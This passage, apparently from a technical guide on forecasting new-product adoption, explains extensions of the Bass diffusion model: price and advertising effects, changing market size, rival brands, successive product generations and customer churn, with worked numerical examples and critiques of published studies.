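Suppose actual sales are 37,800, which is 1,500 above the forecast. Without a prior, the market estimate from that figure would be two million. The filter attributes about 420 of the extra adoptions to a larger m and raises its estimate of m to 1.15 million. A full filter, which also revises p and q, would usually raise the estimate by less.

A Kalman filter can also let the parameters drift by adding a little uncertainty to them each period. Older sales then gradually lose influence, which helps if a product's market is changing but makes the estimates noisier if it is not. The forecaster has to choose the amount of drift, which is hard to judge from early sales.

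Neither method guarantees a better forecast before the peak. Both performed worse than a genetic algorithm in the comparison by Venkatesan, Krishnan and Kumar described earlier, and the results of both methods depend on the priors.

Firms that launch many similar products can update their forecasts with more than the new product's own sales. *Extending Bass for Improved New Product Forecasting at Intel* describes a Bayesian version of the Bass model that also uses leading indicators, data that tend to change before demand does. Each new observation reduces the variance of the forecast. The developers report that the system saved Intel time, lowered forecast errors and cut costs significantly. Such a system suits chip makers because their products have short lives, so they soon have complete sales curves for building the next prior.

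## Adding price, advertising and a changing market size

The Bass equation has no term for price, yet it works for products whose prices fell steeply. Bass correctly dated the peak in colour television sales without any price data, even though Motorola cut the price of a 20-inch set by 23% for a single season. In *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994) argued that price does affect adoption, but that its effect is already included in p, q and m. They added price and advertising to the equation and worked out when the two drop out.

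### The Generalized Bass Model

Their Generalized Bass Model multiplies the hazard by a factor x(t), which stands for current marketing effort:

h(t) = [p + qF(t)] × x(t)

x(t) = 1 + β₁ × (proportional change in price) + β₂ × (proportional change in advertising)

Both changes are rates per period. The price coefficient β₁ is normally negative, so a falling price raises x above 1. When price and advertising stay constant, x equals 1 and the model reduces to the basic Bass model.

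The solution follows the same steps as before, except that the right-hand side now integrates x(t) instead of counting time. The result is cumulative marketing effort:

X(t) = t + β₁·ln[Pr(t)/Pr(0)] + β₂·ln[A(t)/A(0)]

Here Pr is the price and A is advertising. Putting X(t) in place of t gives the new adoption curve:

F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)X(t))] / [1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)X(t))]

Marketing therefore changes how fast the product moves along its curve, but not the curve's shape. With β₁ = −1.5, halving the price moves the product forward by 1.5 × 0.693, or about one year. The formula for x breaks down for extreme changes. With the same β₁, a price rising by more than 67% a year would make x, and therefore the number of new adopters, negative.

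Anyone using the model from the technical note by Lilien and colleagues should check which version they have, because the two treat advertising cuts differently. The note's period-by-period formula counts only increases in advertising, so a cut has no effect on adoption, whereas the cumulative formula in their software slows adoption after a cut. The note also mislabels the cumulative formula as x(t) instead of X(t).

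### Why the plain model fits

Suppose the price falls at 10% a year and β₁ is −1.5. Then x is 1 + 1.5 × 0.10 = 1.15 in every year, and the hazard is

1.15p + 1.15qF(t)

This is an ordinary Bass hazard with both coefficients 15% higher. In the worked case, an analyst who ignores price will estimate p = 0.0345 and q = 0.437 instead of 0.03 and 0.38, and the fit will be perfect. Sales peak after 5.4 years at 127,200 adoptions a year, compared with 6.2 years and 110,600 at a constant price.

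The plain model can also fit sales shaped by less regular influences. Boswijk and colleagues simulated adoption in pairs of countries. One of their models multiplies a country's hazard by one plus a term for current adoptions in the other country, so the multiplier rises and falls over time. Separate plain Bass curves still fit the simulated sales almost perfectly.

The plain model's forecast fails when the pattern of marketing changes. If the price in the example stops falling after year four, adoptions immediately drop by 13%, from 114,500 a year to 99,600. They recover to 110,600 about a year and a half later and then decline. The plain model, fitted to the first four years, still predicts a peak of 127,200. If the firm instead doubles the rate of its price cuts, adoptions reach 143,800 a year. The plain model's coefficients are reliable only if prices keep falling as they did in the past,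 and a forecaster who uses them for another product assumes that its price will fall in the same way.

The steady price decline that explains the good fit also makes the price effect impossible to measure. Setting p = 0.03 and β₁ = −1.5 gives exactly the same sales as setting p = 0.0345 with no price effect and adjusting q to match. More data cannot distinguish the two cases while the price keeps falling at a constant rate.

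### Does price change the speed or the size of the market?

In the Generalized Bass Model, a lower price brings purchases forward but does not increase the total number of buyers, although many people would expect a cheaper product to attract households that could not afford it before. Radas (2005), in *Diffusion Models in Marketing*, reviews models in which price affects either the timing of purchases or the number of eventual buyers. The table compares these approaches using the worked case, with a permanent 10% price cut at the end of year four and a price elasticity or coefficient of −1.5 throughout.

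| What the price cut changes | Adoptions in year 5 | In year 6 | Peak, years after launch | Adoptions per year at the peak | Eventual adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no cut) | 98,000 | 108,000 | 6.2 | 110,600 | 1,000,000 |
| Speed, only while the price is changing | 114,600 | 108,900 | 6.0 | 110,600 | 1,000,000 |
| Speed, for as long as the price is lower | 116,000 | 127,900 | 5.9 | 129,500 | 1,000,000 |
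| Market potential | 108,400 | 123,000 | 6.6 | 129,500 | 1,171,000 |

The Generalized Bass Model, in the second row, predicts that a price cut raises sales for one year, after which they return almost to where they would have been without it. In the other two versions the gain lasts, so sales in the second year after the cut distinguish the Generalized Bass Model from them much better than sales in the first.

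The evidence is divided. *Effect of Price on the Demand for Durables* (Jain and Rao, 1990) compared models on four products and concluded that price influences whether people buy, while the diffusion process determines when. That favours the last row. The study of mobile phones in 17 European countries described earlier also found that lower prices enlarged the market. Bass, Krishnan and Jain compared their model with earlier ways of including price and advertising, and report that both theory and data supported theirs. According to Chen (1999), a thesis on diffusion models, several versions of their model also fitted better than the plain model. This is to be expected, because their model contains the plain one and has more parameters.

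Their theoretical argument is stronger. If the speed depended on the price level, as in the third row, and the price fell 10% a year, the multiplier would grow by about 16% a year. In the worked case, sales would then peak when 56% of eventual adopters had bought, but no Bass curve can peak above 50%. If price worked this way, plain Bass curves should fit badly wherever prices fell for many years. The argument doesn't count against the last row, where price changes the number of buyers. It is also weaker when prices fall slowly, because the skew is then too small to notice in ten or fifteen noisy observations.

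A model that uses price levels also has a statistical problem. Prices of new durables tend to fall while cumulative adoption rises, and any two trending series will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Economists call the result a spurious regression. Bass and Srinivasan (2002), in *A study of 'spurious regression' and model discrimination*, used simulations to study this risk and compared the Generalized Bass Model with a proportional hazard model, which multiplies the hazard by a function of the price level. The same trends complicate a study like Jain and Rao's, which covered only four products.

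Kamakura and Balasubramanian's 1988 model avoids choosing in advance. In Radas's notation, with Y(t) for cumulative adoptions, M(t) for population and Θ for the share of the population that would eventually adopt at a price index of 1, it is

adoptions = [p + qY(t)] × Pr(t)^β₁ × [Θ·M(t)·Pr(t)^β₂ − Y(t)]

The first exponent measures the effect of price on the speed of adoption, and the second measures its effect on market size. If the price has moved irregularly enough, a forecaster can use the data to tell the two effects apart. For planning a factory, it is safer to calculate both cases, because their total numbers of buyers differ by 171,000 after a price cut of only 10%.

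### Advertising

Researchers have also disagreed about whether advertising acts through p or q. Horsky and Simon (1983) made p depend on the logarithm of advertising, so that each extra dollar has less effect than the last. They studied telephone banking at five American banks, and Chen reports that the effect was statistically significant at three. Simon and Sebastian (1987) tested several possibilities on new telephones in West Germany and found that advertising worked best as an influence on q, but warned against generalizing from the result.

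Chen explains that an advertising term may be significant in p alone or in q alone, but that including it in both tends to give unstable or illogical estimates. Leaving advertising out can also mislead, as in the tetracycline study, where the apparent contagion among doctors disappeared once the analysis included the drug companies' advertising. Mishandling price can bias q in either direction. Ignoring price in the Generalized Bass example makes q 15% too high, whereas Jain and Rao found that modelling it wrongly makes q too low.

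### A market that grows

The market potential can also change for reasons unrelated to price. Lilien and colleagues let it grow by a fixed percentage each year and multiply it by the adoption curve, so cumulative adoptions are m(t) × F(t). If the market in the worked case starts at one million and grows by 2% a year, sales peak after 6.7 years at 136,600 adoptions a year, 24% above the peak with a fixed market.

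Part of this increase comes from the assumption that F and m develop independently. Under this assumption, newcomers to the market are as likely as everyone else to own the product from the day they arrive. At the peak, this accounts for about 11,700 of the 136,600 adoptions. Lilien and colleagues think the method works reasonably well when growth is gradual. It can't handle a shrinking market, because it could then predict a fall in cumulative adoptions.

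Mahajan and Peterson (1978) tied m to something observable instead. They used the number of countries in the world to model membership of the United Nations, and housing starts to model American sales of washing machines. Chen notes that both models fitted well but nobody compared them with a model that has a fixed m. A plain model would probably fit about as well when the outside series grows steadily, for the same reason that it fits well when the price falls steadily.

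For many new products the limit is awareness, since people cannot buy something they have not heard of. Kalish (1985) modelled awareness and adoption as two steps, but had no data on awareness and tested only the second. Guseo and Guidolin (2009), in *Modelling a Dynamic Market Potential*, inferred awareness from sales. In their model, links between informed people form along a Bass curve G(t), with its own coefficients p_c and q_c. A group of k people has about k² possible links, so the number of informed people grows with the square root:

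m(t) = K × √G(t)

K is the final market size, and cumulative adoptions are K × √G(t) × F(t).

The awareness part of the model can produce an early dip in sales, which a plain Bass curve cannot. Suppose that people buy as soon as they hear of the product, with K = 1 million, p_c = 0.01 and q_c = 0.5. Sales are 113,500 in the first year, drop to 69,800 in the second and then climb to 101,500 in the seventh. If people take a few years to act on what they hear, the dip fades or disappears.

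Guidolin, who helped develop the model, reports in her section on diffusion models in the survey *Forecasting* (2020) that it forecasts significantly better than the Bass model, mainly because it describes early slowdowns better. The early burst in the example comes partly from how the model counts links, because the square root it uses rises very steeply from zero.

Most of the applications are to medicines. *Modelling dynamic market potential* (Guseo, 2021) extends the model to other kinds of network and reports a significant improvement for a statin, a cholesterol drug, sold in central Italy. Guseo observes that the market potential is nearly always hidden, so sales data alone can't confirm that m(t) tracks awareness rather than, say, doctors' growing confidence in the drug. A few surveys asking who has heard of the product would test this directly.

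A model with a changing market potential, m(t), can fit past sales well and still forecast badly. *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021) fitted models with constant and changing market potentials to the same quarterly figures for worldwide smartphone sales. Two of the models with a changing potential matched the sales data but predicted saturation immediately after 2017. Apple alone shipped roughly two billion more iPhones between 2016 and 2025. Many of those were replacements, which no form of m(t) for first purchases can represent.

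### Recessions, subsidies and shortages

The factor x(t) can also represent events outside the firm's control. The simplest version sets x(t) to 1 + c between two dates and to 1 otherwise, which adds three parameters for the size, start and end of the shock.

Suppose a recession lowers x to 0.7 from year four to year six of the worked case. Adoptions drop from 90,900 a year to 63,700, rise slowly to 75,400, and jump to 107,700 when the recession ends. The peak is still 110,600, but it comes after 6.8 years instead of 6.2. Two years at 0.7 reduce cumulative effort by 0.6 years, so all later adoptions happen 0.6 years late. A subsidy that raises x to 1.3 for two years does the reverse, bringing purchases forward without increasing their total. If the subsidy makes the product affordable to new households, m has to rise as well.

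After a shortage, however, x should rise above 1 for a while, because customers who could not get the product are still waiting when supply returns. Setting x back to 1 would spread their purchases over the following years.

Christmas is a recurring shock of this kind, and Peers and colleagues estimated its effect on flat-screen television sales. The simple December multiplier underestimates m because it raises December's sales without changing F(t), so the extra buyers remain in the pool of people who have yet to buy. If the multiplier acts on the hazard, as in the closed-form solution above, each extra December buyer leaves one fewer person to buy later, and total adoption still cannot exceed m.

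A shock term describes a recession only after it has happened. To use one in a forecast, the analyst has to assume when the next shock will come and how large it will be.

### When to estimate the extra terms

The precision of the estimated price coefficient, β₁, depends mostly on how unevenly the price has fallen. Suppose the analyst knows p, q and m, and has eight annual observations with ordinary noise of 4% of sales. If the yearly price changes vary around their average by 5 percentage points, the standard error of β₁ is about 0.3, small enough to be useful when the true value is −1.5. If they vary by only 1 point, the standard error is about 1.6, larger than the magnitude of the coefficient. Both errors are larger when p, q and m are unknown.

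Estimating the price coefficient from the product's own sales is reasonable when the series runs past the peak and includes some abrupt price changes, such as a price war or a tax. Monthly or quarterly data help if the price changed within years and the model allows for seasonality. A shock is easier to estimate when its dates are known, as with a subsidy, because only its size has to be estimated. Sales from before the peak give a poor estimate of even a fixed market size m, so an analyst should not try to estimate the growth of m from them. Adding terms can also make the estimates drift more, as with the extra shape parameter in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*.

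In other cases the extra terms should come from outside evidence. An earlier version of the technical note by Lilien and colleagues recommends estimating only p and q by regression and letting managers judge the effect of marketing. Price differences between regions, or a trial in a few towns, would give a firmer basis than judgment. Population growth can come from official projections.

With a value for β₁ from an outside source, a forecaster can fit the plain model, calculate x for the past price trend and for the planned one, and multiply the fitted p and q by the new x divided by the old. If the price has been falling at 10% a year and is about to level off, this lowers forecast sales by 9% when β₁ is −1 and by 17% when it is −2. Running the forecast with both values shows how much it depends on β₁, which nobody has measured for this product.

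The forecast also needs future values of every variable in the model. Chen points out that a monopolist can plan its own prices and advertising, whereas a firm in a competitive market has to guess how prices will move. *Beyond diffusion* argues that models with marketing variables lose the simplicity that made the Bass model attractive, and proposes a simple growth model based on whether households can afford the product. A forecaster without a credible price plan should usually use the plain model and state the assumption that past price trends will continue.

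## Adding rival brands and later product generations

The Bass equation describes a whole product category, as if one firm sold everything in it. A manager usually needs a forecast for a single brand, which can lose buyers to a competitor or to a newer version of the product. Modeling either kind of loss requires extra parameters, most of which are hard to estimate from early sales.

### Two brands that share one market

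Let F₁ and F₂ be the shares of the market potential m that have adopted brand 1 and brand 2. Both brands recruit from the same people, the share 1 − F₁ − F₂ who have bought neither. Libai, Muller and Peres (2008), in *The Role of Within-Brand and Cross-Brand Communications in Competitive Growth*, write the growth of the two brands as

dF₁/dt = (p₁ + q₁F₁ + c₁F₂)(1 − F₁ − F₂)

dF₂/dt = (p₂ + q₂F₂ + c₂F₁)(1 − F₁ − F₂)

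The coefficient p is the outside influence on adoption of each brand, such as advertising, and q is the influence of the brand's own adopters. The new coefficient c is cross-brand influence, the effect of the rival's adopters. For example, a person who admires a friend's iPhone may decide to get a smartphone and then buy a Samsung because it costs less. A separate factor x(t) for each brand can account for price differences, as in the Generalized Bass Model.

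Earlier models are special cases. Krishnan, Bass and Kumar (2000) set c equal to q, so it makes no difference which brand an earlier adopter owns. Others set c to zero, so each brand grows only through its own customers. A third group gives each brand its own pool of buyers, which suits brands that serve different people. Shi and Chumnumpan review these versions in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*. However, their equation for a shared pool subtracts only the brand's own adopters from m, so it lets the brands together sell to more than m people.

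Adding the two equations gives an ordinary Bass curve for the category if q₁ + c₂ = q₂ + c₁, which means that an adopter of either brand brings the same number of people into the category. This condition always holds for identical brands, and the category then has an outside influence of P = 2p and an imitation coefficient of Q = q + c.

### A rival enters in year four

Suppose brand 1 starts alone with the values from the worked case, m = 1 million, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. After four years, 233,000 people have bought it. An identical brand then enters, with a cross-brand influence of c = 0.13, about a third of q. The table compares three assumptions about what the entry changes.

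| Effect of the rival | Brand 1, year 5 | Brand 1, year 6 | Rival's first year | Brand 1, eventual adopters | Rival, eventual adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 98,000 | 108,000 | – | 1,000,000 | – |
| Divides the category's sales | 65,700 | 70,200 | 32,300 | 714,000 | 286,000 |
| Also speeds up the category | 96,600 | 99,000 | 52,400 | 706,000 | 294,000 |
| Also raises m by 20% | 108,900 | 116,800 | 61,800 | 818,000 | 382,000 |

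In the second row, the category keeps its old curve and the brands split p and q. In the third, the rival adds its own advertising and word of mouth, so the category's p doubles and its q rises to 0.51. Brand 1 ends with about 710,000 adopters in both rows, but in the year after the rival enters, its sales fall by a third in the second row and hardly at all in the third. In the last row, brand 1's sales that year are higher than they would have been without a rival, although it eventually loses 18% of its adopters. The market would have to grow by 53% for brand 1 to end with as many adopters as it would have had alone.

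Sales just after a rival's launch are therefore a poor measure of how much the rival hurts brand 1. When the rival speeds up adoption of the whole category, it mostly attracts people who would have bought brand 1 several years later, so the loss appears only when brand 1 runs out of those buyers.

The third row also shows the rival starting faster than brand 1 did. It sells 52,400 units in its first year, compared with 35,800 for brand 1, because 233,000 people already own a similar product and talk about it. Yet brand 1's lead keeps growing. Subtracting one equation from the other shows why. For identical brands,

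d(F₁ − F₂)/dt = (q − c)(F₁ − F₂)(1 − F)

where F is the share of the market that has bought either brand. Dividing by the category's growth, (P + QF)(1 − F), and integrating gives

lead = lead at entry × [(P + QF)/(P + QF₀)]^((q − c)/(q + c))

with F₀ the share adopted at entry. By the end of the diffusion, the term in square brackets is 3.19 and the exponent is 0.49. The lead therefore grows by a factor of 1.76, from 233,000 to 411,000. If c equals q, the exponent is zero and the lead never changes.

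Libai and colleagues use the term "dual pattern" for a fast start by the follower combined with a widening lead for the first brand. In their simulations, the follower's p and q had to be, on average, 2.14 times the first brand's for the follower to catch up within 30 periods.

### Evidence from mobile phones

Most of the evidence comes from mobile telephony, because governments licensed operators one at a time and the operators counted their subscribers. Krishnan, Bass and Kumar studied six local American markets in which a third operator joined two existing ones. The effect of entry varied by market. In one, the market potential stayed at 1.11 million and the category's quarterly coefficient of imitation rose by 20%, from 0.142 to 0.171. In another, the coefficient stayed the same and the potential rose by 8%, from 638,000 to 689,000. In a third, the potential rose by 5% and the coefficient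 by 32%. The government granted the third licences in 1994 and the data end in 1996, so each estimate is based on at most twelve quarters of competition.

They also tried to forecast the third operator as a separate market, using only its sales before the peak, but the software found no solution. Fitting the same sales as part of the category did produce estimates. A late entrant's sales can grow rapidly even when the category is close to its peak, so a manager who looks only at the brand will overestimate its future sales.

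Libai and colleagues used annual subscriber counts for the first two operators in 16 West European countries, up to 2005. On average, the first operator was alone for 7.8 years and took 8.1 years to reach takeoff, while the second took 2.9. They report that the gap between the operators widened significantly in 12 countries and stayed roughly constant in four. Britain is one of the four, but the slope of its gap is negative and significant at the 5% level they use, so the second operator was catching up there.

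An example from Sweden shows why the distinction matters to managers. Tele2 entered the market in 1992 and won 400,000 subscribers in four years, while the former monopoly, TeliaSonera, had needed nine years to reach that number. According to press reports of the time, TeliaSonera's managers began to consider layoffs. But TeliaSonera remained the market leader, and its lead over Tele2 hardly changed.

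Second operators may also have taken off quickly because they launched later. All eight that launched in 1995 or later took off after exactly two years, while the eight that launched earlier took 3.9 years on average. Phones were becoming cheaper and digital networks were spreading across the continent, so a late launch date alone could account for much of the difference. Libai and colleagues found that second operators took off sooner where the first operator had more customers, but the correlation, −0.46, was not significant at the 5% level.

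The estimates of c are also less reliable than the summary figures suggest. Libai and colleagues report that cross-brand influence was on average 0.55 times as strong as within-brand influence. Without Germany, where the estimated ratio is 3.65, the average falls to 0.35, which is close to the median and is why the example uses c = 0.13. In four countries the estimate of c is zero. The model also fitted the data no better than versions that set c to zero or made it equal to q. All three explained 63% to 65% of the variation on average and forecast about equally well two steps ahead. A forecaster cannot determine from subscriber counts alone how much a rival's word of mouth will benefit the brand.

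They also tested whether the ratio of c to q, or differences in price, customer losses, technology and two other factors, explained how fast the gap widened. Only the ratio was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. The test estimated seven coefficients from just 12 countries. The ratio also came from the same subscriber curves as the gap, so some association was almost guaranteed.

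The dual pattern assumes that the brands are similar. A better product can reverse it, although it has to be much better if the pioneer already has many customers. In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) studied 13 brands in two markets where an innovative late entrant overtook the pioneer.

### The launch date

Savin and Terwiesch (2005), in *Optimal Product Launch Times in a Duopoly*, used the two-brand equations to calculate the effect of a launch delay. They took p = 0.0163 and q = 0.325 for the category from Bass's 1969 article and divided outside influence equally between the brands. If 90% of each brand's word of mouth benefits that brand and 10% benefits its rival, a brand that launches one year before its rival has reached only 0.9% of the market when the rival arrives. By the formula for the lead, however, it ends with 54.7% of all adopters and the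 rival with 45.3%. If only 70% of the word of mouth stays with the brand, the final lead shrinks from 9.4 to 2.9 percentage points. At 50%, the lead stays at the 0.9 points the brand had when its rival launched.

A firm can also use the extra time before launch to reduce its production costs. Savin and Terwiesch show that if it stops when another week would lose as much in sales as it saves in production, it may have found only a local optimum. This is because the sales lost to a week's delay do not rise or fall steadily with the gap between launches. The loss is greatest when both firms launch together if word of mouth is mostly about the brand, but when one firm is already some way ahead if it is mostly about the category. For the same reason, a firm that learns of a rival's delay may do better to bring its own launch forward than to take more time.

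Their formula for eventual sales contained an error, so the version to program is the corrected one in Guseo and Mortarino (2010), *Correction to the Paper "Optimal Product Launch Times in a Duopoly"*. The error does not affect the formula above for identical brands, which follows directly from the equations.

### What an incumbent can know before the rival launches

Courts and companies sometimes need to know how many sales a rival has taken. Savin and Terwiesch cite a 1993 study by Mahajan, Sharma and Buzzell that estimated Polaroid's losses after Kodak entered the instant camera market and infringed Polaroid's patents. That study could use sales data from both brands. *A Prelaunch Diffusion Model for Evaluating Market Defense Strategies*, published by Roberts, Nelson and Morrison in 2005, deals with the harder problem of choosing an incumbent's defence before the rival has sold anything.

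At that stage, the incumbent's sales provide information only about p₁, q₁ and m, and little about m if sales have yet to peak. Estimates of the rival's p₂ and q₂, both cross-brand coefficients and any market growth have to come from surveys or from similar entries elsewhere. The choice of c matters a great deal. In the example with an identical rival in year four, the rival eventually takes 155,000 buyers if c is zero and 371,000 if c is 0.32. These are the lowest and highest ratios in the countries Libai and colleagues studied, excluding Germany.

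A forecaster can't tell from the rival's launch sales how much it depends on the incumbent's customers, because those sales depend only on the sum p₂ + c₂F₁. With F₁ = 0.233, for example, p₂ = 0.03 and c₂ = 0.13 give about the same launch sales as p₂ = 0.06 and c₂ = 0. In the first case, the rival relies partly on the incumbent's customers to attract buyers, and in the second it relies only on its own advertising. Sales data can separate the two cases only later, as F₁ and F₂ change. Until then, the forecaster can ask the rival's first buyers how they heard of the product.

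Medicines are a natural application, since doctors influence one another's prescriptions. Libai and colleagues expect the pioneer's advantage to be smaller for medicines when later drugs are better, and they doubt that it applies to generics, where insurers rather than doctors often make the choice. Guseo and Mortarino fitted a model to the cumulative sales of two competing drugs, which made their estimates look more precise than they were, for the reason given in the section on estimation. The same problem affects any attempt to measure influence between brands from cumulative sales.

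### Successive generations

A new generation of a product differs from a rival brand in one important way. People who already own the old generation move to the new one, so use of the old generation falls. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, combined this substitution with the Bass curve. For three generations the model is

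S₁ = F₁b₁(1 − F₂)

S₂ = F₂(b₂ + F₁b₁)(1 − F₃)

S₃ = F₃[b₃ + F₂(b₂ + F₁b₁)]

Each F is a Bass curve that is zero until its own generation launches. The quantity b is a × m, where m is the number of additional adopters a generation brings in and a is the number of units each buys per period. For memory chips, which computer makers buy continuously, S is sales per period. For a product that people keep, such as a phone subscription, a equals 1 and S is the number of units in use.

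The factor (1 − F₂) removes people from the first generation when they move to the second, and the term F₂F₁b₁ adds them there. Langrené and colleagues misplace a bracket in their version of S₃, which makes it multiply the second generation's market by the third's.

Suppose the first generation has b₁ = 1 million, the next two add 300,000 each, and all three have p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. The second generation arrives in year five and the third in year ten. At the end of year twelve, F₁ = 0.909, F₂ = 0.549 and F₃ = 0.085. The units in use follow in four steps:

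1. Without any successor, the first generation would have 0.909 × 1,000,000 = 908,700 users.
2. Of these, 54.9% have moved on, which leaves S₁ = 409,800.
3. The second generation draws on 300,000 + 908,700 people and has reached 54.9% of them, or 663,600. Of these, 8.5% have moved on to the third, which leaves S₂ = 607,100.
4. The third generation draws on 300,000 + 663,600 people and has reached 8.5% of them, so S₃ = 82,000.

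The total is 1,098,900, which also equals F₁b₁ + F₂b₂ + F₃b₃. Substitution moves users between generations without changing the total number of users, and a new generation enlarges the market only through its own b. The misplaced bracket would make S₃ 31 billion.

The number of first-generation users peaks just before the end of year nine at 568,000, little more than half of that generation's potential. A forecaster who fitted a Bass curve to the first generation alone would mistake this peak for saturation and set m far too low.

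Norton and Bass applied the model to semiconductors, including successive generations of memory chips, and argued that p and q change little from one generation to the next. This assumption makes the model useful for forecasting because three generations need five parameters instead of nine, and a firm launching a new generation can reuse p and q from the previous one. Only the new generation's b has to be estimated from something other than past sales.

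The evidence that p and q stay constant across generations is mixed. Shi and Chumnumpan cite a 2010 study of 39 generations of 12 products, in which Stremersch, Muller and Peres found that later generations took off sooner. They attributed this to the passage of time and found no change in p and q. Other researchers prefer separate values for each generation, or a constant p with a changing q. When Liu fitted each generation of IBM mainframes separately, the estimate of q fell from 0.66 to 0.44 over four generations. If the coefficients do change, a forecast that reuses an earlier generation's values will put the next generation's peak at the wrong date.

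*Innovation diffusion with generation substitution effects* (Michalakelis et al., 2010) applies a related model to the shift from second- to third-generation mobile phone networks in several European countries and reports quite accurate forecasts.

### Switchers, leapfroggers and repeat buyers

The Norton–Bass model doesn't record whether the people who move to the second generation ever bought the first. Some are switchers, who own the old product and replace it. Others are leapfroggers, who would have bought the old product but go straight to the new one. Differentiating the term F₁F₂b₁ separates them:

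people moving per year = F₁·(dF₂/dt)·b₁ + F₂·(dF₁/dt)·b₁

The first part is the number of owners who switch, and the second is the number of people who would have bought the old product at that point but choose the new one instead. At the end of year eight in the example, 48,300 people a year are switching and 14,600 are leapfrogging. Over the whole diffusion, about 167,000 of the million people in the first generation's market never buy it, so a firm that expected a million first-generation sales would sell about 830,000, although its forecast of the number of people using either product would be correct.

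Jiang and Jain (2012) built this distinction into the model without adding parameters in *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion*, and they report that their version fits and forecasts better overall than earlier models. The distinction matters most to a firm forecasting revenue, because switchers pay twice and leapfroggers only once.

Repeat purchases cause a similar ambiguity. Langrené and colleagues describe a 2001 extension by Bass and Bass that separates first-time sales from repeat sales, which the original model adds together in b. *Modelling successive generations for products-in-use and number of products sold* argues that the Norton–Bass equations describe products in use rather than products sold, because once some buyers have moved on, a generation always has fewer users than buyers. A forecaster fitting the model to a product that people keep therefore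 has to know whether the data count products in use or products sold. Fitting it to annual phone shipments, for example, would treat a decline in new purchases as people abandoning their phones. Lotfi, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Sales of Multigeneration Technology Products*, cover the case in which firms release new generations often and customers buy again frequently.

Another approach bases forecasts on how good each product is. *A Population-Growth Model for Multiple Generations of Technology Products* tested such a model on Intel's high-end desktop processors. Forecasts were better when a processor's strength was measured by performance rather than performance per dollar, probably because buyers of expensive processors care little about price. The model also did better than the Bass and Norton–Bass models at forecasting many months ahead. A chip's performance is known before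 it goes on sale, so it is a more practical input than a value of b estimated from early sales.

Researchers have also used these models to study when a firm should release the next generation. Mahajan and Muller (1996) studied IBM mainframes in *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations* and concluded that a firm should launch a new generation either as soon as it is ready or much later, when the current generation has matured. The choice depends partly on the relative sizes of the two markets. For subscription products, Jiang, Jain and Qu (2019) found in *Optimal Market Entry Timing for Successive Generations of Technological Innovations* that the firm should release the new generation at once or not at all.

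### Brands and generations together

Shi and Chumnumpan combined the Norton–Bass model with competition between brands, for technology markets where rival brands each sell several generations. They tested it on Japanese mobile subscriptions to NTT DoCoMo, au and Softbank from 1996 to 2010, during the move from second- to third-generation networks. Besides each brand's p, q and market sizes, the model has one coefficient for customers that brands take from one another and one for what customers learn about a brand from its competitors. With K brands and L generations it needs 2K + KL + 2 parameters, or 17 for these three operators and three generations. Shi and Chumnumpan reduced the number to 12 by fixing the sizes of the tiny first-generation markets and giving two operators the same p and q.

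Both competition coefficients were negative, at −0.19 and −0.29, so competition slowed adoption and upgrading. Shi and Chumnumpan suggest that incompatible network standards confused customers. With the same total of 12 parameters, the model reduced the sum of squared errors by 46% compared with separate Norton–Bass models for each operator.

| Average forecast error | Separate Norton–Bass models | Brands and generations together |
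|---|---|---|
| 5 months ahead | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 months | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 20 months | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| 30 months | 9.9% | 5.0% |

Each row gives the average over a forecast period of that length. The combined model does better only over the longer periods, and even then not for every operator. For au's third-generation service, the combined model's error over 30 months was 8.1%, compared with 0.6% for the separate model, so the model that describes the market best on average would have misled this operator. The fit to the whole series gives au a total market potential of 30.5 million subscribers, but the reported errors imply that au already had about 32 million on its third-generation network alone.

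According to Langrené and colleagues, Altinkemer and Shen (2008) took a similar approach to competition between two firms, using Sony and Microsoft as the example. As brands and generations are added, the model soon has too many parameters to estimate from a few years of sales. Shi and Chumnumpan had 838 monthly observations, while a firm with two annual series has perhaps a dozen.

### Services whose customers leave

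The Bass model assumes that an adopter stays an adopter. Subscribers to a phone or television service can cancel, which the industry calls churn. Langrené and colleagues give a version with an extra term for people who leave at a rate μ. Without its random element, the equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

where F is now the share of the market that currently subscribes, and people who leave can join again on the same terms as everyone else. Subscriptions level off at the share F* at which joiners and leavers balance. In the worked case with μ = 0.10 a year, F* is 76%. The service then has 762,000 subscribers and still signs up about 76,000 people every year to replace those who leave.

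The equation can be rewritten as an ordinary Bass model for the number of subscribers, with

p′ = p/F*, q′ = qF*, m′ = mF*

Here, p′ = 0.039, q′ = 0.289 and m′ = 762,000. A plain Bass curve therefore fits the subscriber count perfectly without showing that customers are leaving. Its m′ correctly forecasts subscribers but understates both the number of people who could use the service and the number of sign-ups the firm must handle. If the firm improved its service and halved churn, subscriptions would rise above m′, to 88% of the market.

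When a market has two operators, many customers who leave one join the other. In Libai and colleagues' data, both operators lost about 2.3% of their customers a month, or 24% a year. If the larger has a million customers and the smaller 300,000, and everyone who leaves one joins the other, the larger loses 240,000 a year and gains 72,000. It has to attract another 168,000 customers a year to keep its size.

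Libai and colleagues used this assumption to estimate the number of first-time customers and found that, with this correction, the first operator's lead widened faster in all 16 countries. But the corrected figures are too large. In Finland, the lead grows by 21.5% of the market potential a year, which would add up to 2.8 times the market potential over the 13 years of competition. The number of first-time customers cannot exceed the market potential, so the corrected figures must include some people more than once, perhaps because many who cancelled took out a new contract with the same operator.

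*When to Adopt a Service Innovation* (Paç, Savin and Velu) extends the two-brand equations to a market with two incumbents and an entrant, where customers move between firms and an innovation may enlarge the market. Fitting such a model requires more data than subscriber totals. An operator's account records show who joined for the first time, who came back and who left, so a forecaster can fit the adoption curve to first-time customers alone.

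## Testing the forecast and stating its uncertainty

Price effects, rival brands and extra groups of consumers all add parameters to the model. With least squares, an extra parameter never lowers R², the share of the variation in past sales that the curve accounts for, so a high R² is weak evidence that the parameter helps the forecast. In Bemmaor and Zheng's German data on mobile social networking, versions of their model that fitted the past more closely gave less accurate forecasts.

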